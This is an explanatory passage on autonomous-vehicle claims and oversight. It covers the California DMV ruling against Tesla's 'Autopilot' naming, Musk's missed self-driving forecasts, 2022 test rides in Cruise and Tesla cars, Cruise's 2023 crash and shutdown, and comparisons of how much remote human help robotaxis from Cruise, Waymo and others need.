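California's DMV took up the complaint that some engineers had reportedly made when Tesla chose the name. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and violated state law. The DMV adopted those findings in December, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Tesla had also advertised that its system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat",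 which its cars could not do then or when the DMV ruled. The judge wrote that the naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", Electrek (2026) reported.

Tesla argued that the First Amendment protected its advertising, and that the DMV had ignored its warnings to drivers. It also said that "not one single customer came forward" in the case, according to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars, but the DMV instead gave the company time to change its marketing. By February 2026 Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, which ended the threat of suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving".

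Customers were suing in federal court over similar claims. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* explains that the judges saw no proof that every customer in the group had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. That reason leaves open whether the statement was true.

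The engineers' reported doubts about the hardware look reasonable in hindsight. Tesla has since changed its Autopilot hardware, and by late 2021 it was offering free upgrades to owners of cars with the 2016 version. Those cars probably wouldn't have needed an upgrade if they already had everything required for Level 5.

The California ruling likewise supports the engineers' objection to "Autopilot", but it doesn't show that they raised it at the time. The evidence for that still comes from three anonymous people. The accounts of Ockerse's meeting with Musk and of the team's surprise in 2016 also remain unconfirmed. Two former employees said that Sterling Anderson, who then led Autopilot, had warned the sales and marketing staff not to call the technology "autonomous" or "self-driving", but this is unconfirmed too.

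### Musk's forecasts

Musk made his forecasts in public, so reporting them does not depend on anonymous sources. At the end of 2015 he told Fortune that Tesla had all the pieces of a self-driving car and only had to refine them. Less than a month after Brown's death in 2016, he called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem".

Tesla's latest forecasts are for 2027. On an October 2026 earnings call, the company said customers' cars would get unsupervised FSD, which doesn't need a driver to watch it, in the middle of 2027. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, observed that the usual answer had been the end of the following year. On December 3, Musk told shareholders he would be "shocked" if the software didn't work everywhere in the world in 2027, according to trend's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026). He has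 also been too optimistic about regulators. 刘 (2026) reported in *特斯拉股东大会划重点* that Musk predicted in January that Europe and China would approve FSD in February, and that he was still waiting in December.

| Date | Forecast or target | Outcome by December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2015 | Teslas drive themselves within about two years | Missed; owners still have to supervise | Deccan Herald |
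| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from coast to coast by the end of 2017 | Missed, and apparently missed again in 2018 | The Drive |
| January 2021 | Teslas drive themselves more reliably than a human that year | Missed; Musk called FSD "not great" that August | Deccan Herald |
| January 2026 | Europe and China approve FSD in February | Missed; Musk hoped for both approvals in December | 刘 |
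| October 2026 | Unsupervised FSD in customers' cars by mid-2027 | Not yet due | Dow |
| December 2026 | The software works worldwide in 2027 | Not yet due | trend |

The coast-to-coast drive should have been the easiest of these to deliver, since it needed only one car and one route, and Tesla could choose both.

The October target will be easy to check by seeing whether owners are allowed to stop watching the road by the middle of 2027. The December forecast is vaguer because Musk said that where people could use the software would depend on regulators. He could therefore claim that it worked in countries where nobody was allowed to use it unsupervised.

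### Tesla's robotaxis today

Tesla has more to show than it did in 2015 or 2021. Its robotaxis now operate in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to 刘. They include the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, which began carrying paying passengers in Austin on September 3 and later in Dallas. Miami is due to follow on December 10, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). The service is still much smaller than Waymo's.

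Tesla said at the shareholder meeting that more than 1,000 Cybercabs were in Texas, a figure that may include cars not carrying passengers. In October, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimated that there were about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis, including both Cybercabs and Model Ys.

Tesla also said its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million miles autonomously. It reported that the service caused no injuries and hit no pedestrians or cyclists between January 22 and October 18, according to 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). These figures are unaudited. NHTSA is considering whether to investigate a petition's allegation, supported by three videos, that the robotaxis sped in school zones.

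The Cybercab also has a legal problem. US rules generally require a foot-operated brake pedal. A manufacturer can apply for an exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles, but Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab met the standards, according to trend. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the day the car entered service, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Musk still plans to sell a few Cybercabs to customers in December.

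## Rides in the cars and figures on human help

Metz could judge some of the companies' claims by riding in the cars. In 2022 he spent an evening in one of Cruise's driverless cars and a day in a customer's Tesla, and both cars made mistakes during his rides.

### San Francisco, September 2022

Cruise invited reporters to its headquarters on a Tuesday evening to ride in its driverless cars. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, warned that the cars might get "confused" and that technicians might have to retrieve one, but said this was extremely rare. Cruise opened its small night service an hour early for the reporters. Metz and a photographer, Jason Henry, ordered a round trip from a restaurant to Grace Cathedral, about three miles away. The app estimated 21 minutes, about 50% longer than an Uber would typically take.

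Much of the driving was good. The car steered around a construction zone and an illegally parked truck, and it waited for pedestrians to cross. But it swerved as it passed some teenagers sitting on the window ledges of a Mercedes, perhaps because the software classified them as pedestrians, and it skidded to a stop in a crosswalk as a light turned red. It also kept slowing down in the middle of empty blocks for no reason Metz could see.

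About five miles into the trip, the car was approaching a left turn at one of the city's busier corners when it pulled over instead of turning. A voice announced that "a potential collision was detected." Henry had just propped an iPhone on the half-open window with a small tripod, one leg of which was outside the glass. The voice said the ride would resume shortly, but it never did, and the two men had to get out and leave the car for a technician.

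Cruise said the tripod caused the stop. According to the company, its cars pull over if an object sticks out unsafely or someone tries to climb out of a window, but usually not if a passenger just waves a hand. Passengers can tell that a car has stopped but often not why, so this explanation relies on the company's word.

Metz also described two failures at Cruise. On June 3, two days after the company got its permit to charge for driverless rides, one of its cars stopped partway through a left turn across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. The software had predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, but the speeding Prius went straight and hit the car. Cruise suspended such turns and updated its software. At the end of that month, the company had trouble communicating with many of its cars, which gathered in one place and blocked traffic.

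### Jacksonville, August 2022

Chuck Cook, a 53-year-old airline pilot, had been testing Full Self-Driving for Tesla for more than two years. Over six hours, his Model Y drove on highways, city streets, bridges and roundabouts, attempting more than 40 unprotected left turns. Musk and Tesla did not respond to requests to take part in the article, which Jordan News reprinted.

The car made its worst mistakes on ordinary streets. On the way to lunch, it turned onto a short street beside a motel and veered into the motel's parking lot, so Cook took over. They drove around the motel and tried again. This time the car jerked over a low curb into the lot and nearly hit a parked vehicle. Judging by the dashboard display, the software seemed to have trouble detecting the curb. Later, in the shade of some large oaks, the car abruptly turned right and went the wrong way down a one-way street.

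Many of the left turns were at one spot near Cook's home. The car had to cross three lanes of traffic, fit through a gap in the median and merge into three more lanes. In Cook's online videos, it sometimes got stuck at the median with its rear bumper sticking out into traffic. Musk saw the videos and promised to solve "Chuck's turn", and Tesla sent test cars to the neighborhood for several weeks. A version of the software released after Metz's visit handled the turn much more precisely in heavy traffic.

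Cook later drove past the motel six more times. The car stayed on the road three times and entered the parking lot three times, though less sharply than before. Cook was impressed by the progress but knew that Tesla's engineers were paying special attention to his car, and that other cars might do worse in places nobody had studied so closely.

### What a ride can show

A single ride can prove that a kind of failure exists. The ride in Jacksonville showed that Tesla's software did not always recognize a curb or a one-way street. Cameras recorded the whole drive, which makes this evidence stronger than a passenger's memory.

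A ride is very weak evidence of how often a failure happens. Three errors in six passes is a rate of 50%, but with so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%. That range applies only to one car on one street, which Cook revisited because the car had already failed there. The 40 left turns aren't a representative sample either, since many were at the intersection Tesla was working hardest to fix.

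Rides also become less informative as the cars improve. Suppose a car makes a serious mistake once every 1,000 miles on average. A reporter who rides in it for 100 miles has about a 90% chance of seeing none, and could easily conclude that the problem was solved. Jake Fisher of Consumer Reports, who had used Full Self-Driving, worried that owners would draw the same conclusion. He told the Times that people get complacent as such a system gets better, but that "it will still do the unexpected."

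Experts told Metz that no system could handle every possible situation on any road without something like human reasoning. Andrew Clare of Nuro said that such technology, called artificial general intelligence (AGI), was "still very, very far away" and that even our children shouldn't count on it to get around in cars. Many forecasts have since become much shorter. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of a minimal form of AGI before 2028 at more than 50%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. But the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050 for a demanding milestone, AI that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Waymo's expansion to 14 cities shows that a useful robotaxi service didn't need AGI,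 partly because people help the cars when the software is unsure.

### The workers behind Cruise's cars

The November 2023 New York Times investigation by Metz, Tripp Mickle and Yiwen Lu, *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly*, gave figures on how much human help Cruise's cars needed. The blogger dshr quotes the main ones in *Robotaxi Economics* (2023). Cruise had 400 cars, half of them in San Francisco, and a "vast operations staff" of 1.5 workers per vehicle. Two people familiar with the operation said workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles. GM had spent an average of $588 million a quarter on Cruise over the previous year, 42% more than a year earlier, while the average ride in San Francisco brought in $10.50.

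Vogt replied on Hacker News that the cars were getting remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex cities. He said this was already low enough that reducing it further wouldn't save much money. According to Teslarati, he added that the Times's figure measured how often the cars started an assistance session, and that they resolved many sessions themselves before a human looked.

A Cruise spokeswoman then told CNBC that a session typically occurred every four to five miles, and that there was about one remote adviser for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. The cars often requested help before it was clear they needed it, for instance when construction blocked their path. The advisers gave them "wayfinding intel" but did not control them remotely, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*.

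Cruise therefore confirmed the less frequent end of the Times's range but disputed what the number meant. If a car averaged 12 miles an hour in city traffic, it would take 20 to 25 minutes to drive four to five miles. Sessions that took up 2% to 4% of that time would last between 24 seconds and a minute. That is far less help than driving the car remotely, but a human was still involved, or at least on call, a few times an hour.

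Most of the workers counted in the figure of 1.5 per car probably did jobs other than advising cars remotely, though Dshr treats them as remote drivers who cost more than the drivers they replaced. Remote advisers worked 40 hours a week and the control room never closed, so keeping one desk staffed took a little over four people. At one desk for every 15 to 20 cars, that comes to between 0.2 and 0.3 advisers per car. Cruise also employed customer service staff and roadside dispatchers, and someone had to clean and charge the cars.

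Dshr's other calculation divides GM's spending by the size of the fleet, which gives nearly $6 million per car per year. This overstates what a car cost to run, because much of the money went into developing the technology and preparing new cities, but it does show how far Cruise was from covering its costs.

### The crash and the end of Cruise's service

Cruise was already in trouble when those figures came out. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

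Mathews (2024), in *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to...*, reconstructed what happened in the Arizona control room. By the time a three-second video reached the remote advisers, the software had already misclassified the crash as a side collision and begun to pull over. More advisers would not have helped, because the car didn't wait for them. Metz had explained a year earlier that Cruise designed its cars to pull over when something went wrong, which caused only an inconvenience on his ride.

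Cruise employees did not mention the dragging when they met with regulators. They played a video that showed it, but internet problems limited what some officials saw. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise took its whole fleet off the road, Vogt resigned, and GM laid off about 900 people.

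Insiders had told the Times that Cruise put speed ahead of safety in its race with Waymo. Mathews interviewed 11 former employees and contract workers, and some of them agreed. "These vehicles were not ready," one said. Another said Cruise had tested the cars thoroughly before the 2022 launch. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

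According to kvynlim's timeline, *Cruise Autonomous Vehicle Division*, GM announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business and absorbed what was left of Cruise in February 2025. Waymo then had no driverless rival in San Francisco, which had been the first city where two competing driverless companies operated side by side (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025, *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale*).

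### Guidance or control?

The Times covered remote help again in September 2024 with an article on Zoox, whose technicians draw new routes for cars that meet an unfamiliar obstacle. NextDraft's *Me and My RC* quoted the article and jokingly asked whether this made the taxis remote control cars, and Jalopnik wrote that the staff can control the cars in some situations. The quoted passages support only the narrower claim that the technician proposes a route and the car drives it.

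Industry guidelines make the same distinction. In remote assistance, a human advises the software, which stays in charge of the driving. In remote driving, a human drives the car from a distance. Koopman argues in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that the distinction lets companies avoid accountability. A remote assistant may have to decide whether a traffic light is green, or whether a shape in the road is a person. If the assistant gets this wrong, someone can be hurt, whether or not the assistant has a steering wheel.

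In January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote worker gave it an incorrect command, and a moped rider with a green light fell, apparently while reacting to the car. No injuries were reported. Federal investigators later found that another Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after getting incorrect information from a remote worker, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo had told the senator that its software can reject suggestions from staff, but these cases show that it doesn't always reject bad ones.

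Tesla told Markey that its remote workers can take control of a car, not just give it guidance, and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

### Do Waymo's cars need less help?

Waymo's California data appears to show that its cars need human help far less often than Cruise's did. According to Hubbard, Waymo reported 161,824 remote-assistance stops in 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026. That is about one every 206 miles, compared with one intervention every 2.5 to five miles for Cruise, which would make Waymo's rate 40 to 80 times lower.

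But the two companies' numbers measure different things. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (2024) defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of a minimum length in which the car cannot continue without outside help. The minimum is 30 seconds for fleet-wide totals and two minutes for reports on individual incidents. Waymo treats its fleet-level stoppage data as confidential, so the published count probably uses the two-minute minimum.

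| Figure | What it counts | Events per 1,000 miles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, from two people familiar with its operations, 2023 | Interventions by workers | 200–400 | dshr |
| Cruise, from the company, 2023 | Remote sessions, including ones that the car started before it was sure it needed help | 200–250 | Gizmodo |
| Waymo in California, third quarter of 2026 | Stops above a minimum length that the car could not end without help | 4.9 | Hubbard |

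California's count excludes cases in which a Waymo car sends a question and receives an answer while still moving, or after ten seconds at the curb. Cruise's figure included such cases. If Cruise's sessions typically lasted less than a minute, as the estimate above suggests, most of them would probably not have appeared in a count like Waymo's.

Waymo's figure may also be too high in one respect. Waymo (2026) told the commission that it can't always tell whether a car needed the help it got unless an expert reviews the stop. Some of the stops may just be cars waiting in traffic.

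Staffing allows a fairer comparison. In 2026, according to Futurism, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Cruise had one for every 15 to 20. Waymo therefore needed between a third and a half as many people per car, which is a real improvement but far less than 40-fold. The comparison is rough because not all of Waymo's cars are on the road at once, and its 70 agents include a team that handles collisions and calls from the police.

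Averages also don't show what happens when many cars need help at once. On December 20, 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it's safe to proceed. From about 5 p.m., the cars sent so many requests that answers took longer than usual, and some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service about an hour later.

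Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times in the affected area. In more than 96% of those stops, the car then drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo says it has since added alerts for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. A small remote staff is enough only when the cars need help at different times.

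### What the companies won't disclose

In February 2026 Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven refused to say. Markey is a critic of the industry and the report's language is harsh, but the refusals are documented. Cruise disclosed such a figure in 2023, but only after the Times had published one.

The companies answered some other questions. Half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, and Waymo requires them to have a local driver's license rather than an American one. Messages between these workers and the cars take an average of 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for workers in the United States. Senator Edward J. Markey's office considers the delay a safety risk but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established how much delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

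Earlier disclosures were also hard to interpret. Senator Edward J. Markey's letter to the companies cites a former Waymo operator who reportedly had to disengage the driving system and intervene about 30 times a day. But Waymo reported only 21 disengagements for all of 2020, over more than 600,000 miles. Markey's office says the reason for the gap is unclear. The operator and the company may have been counting different things, as Cruise and the Times were in 2023.

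California could have collected a more useful number, the count of all calls for remote assistance. When the utilities commission was writing its rules, San Francisco's transportation agencies suggested that reports of every call could be helpful, even if many calls didn't indicate a problem. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only the cases in which staff had to retrieve a stopped car. The commission chose a requirement between the two, so the public can see how often Waymo's cars get stuck in California but not how many calls for remote assistance there are.
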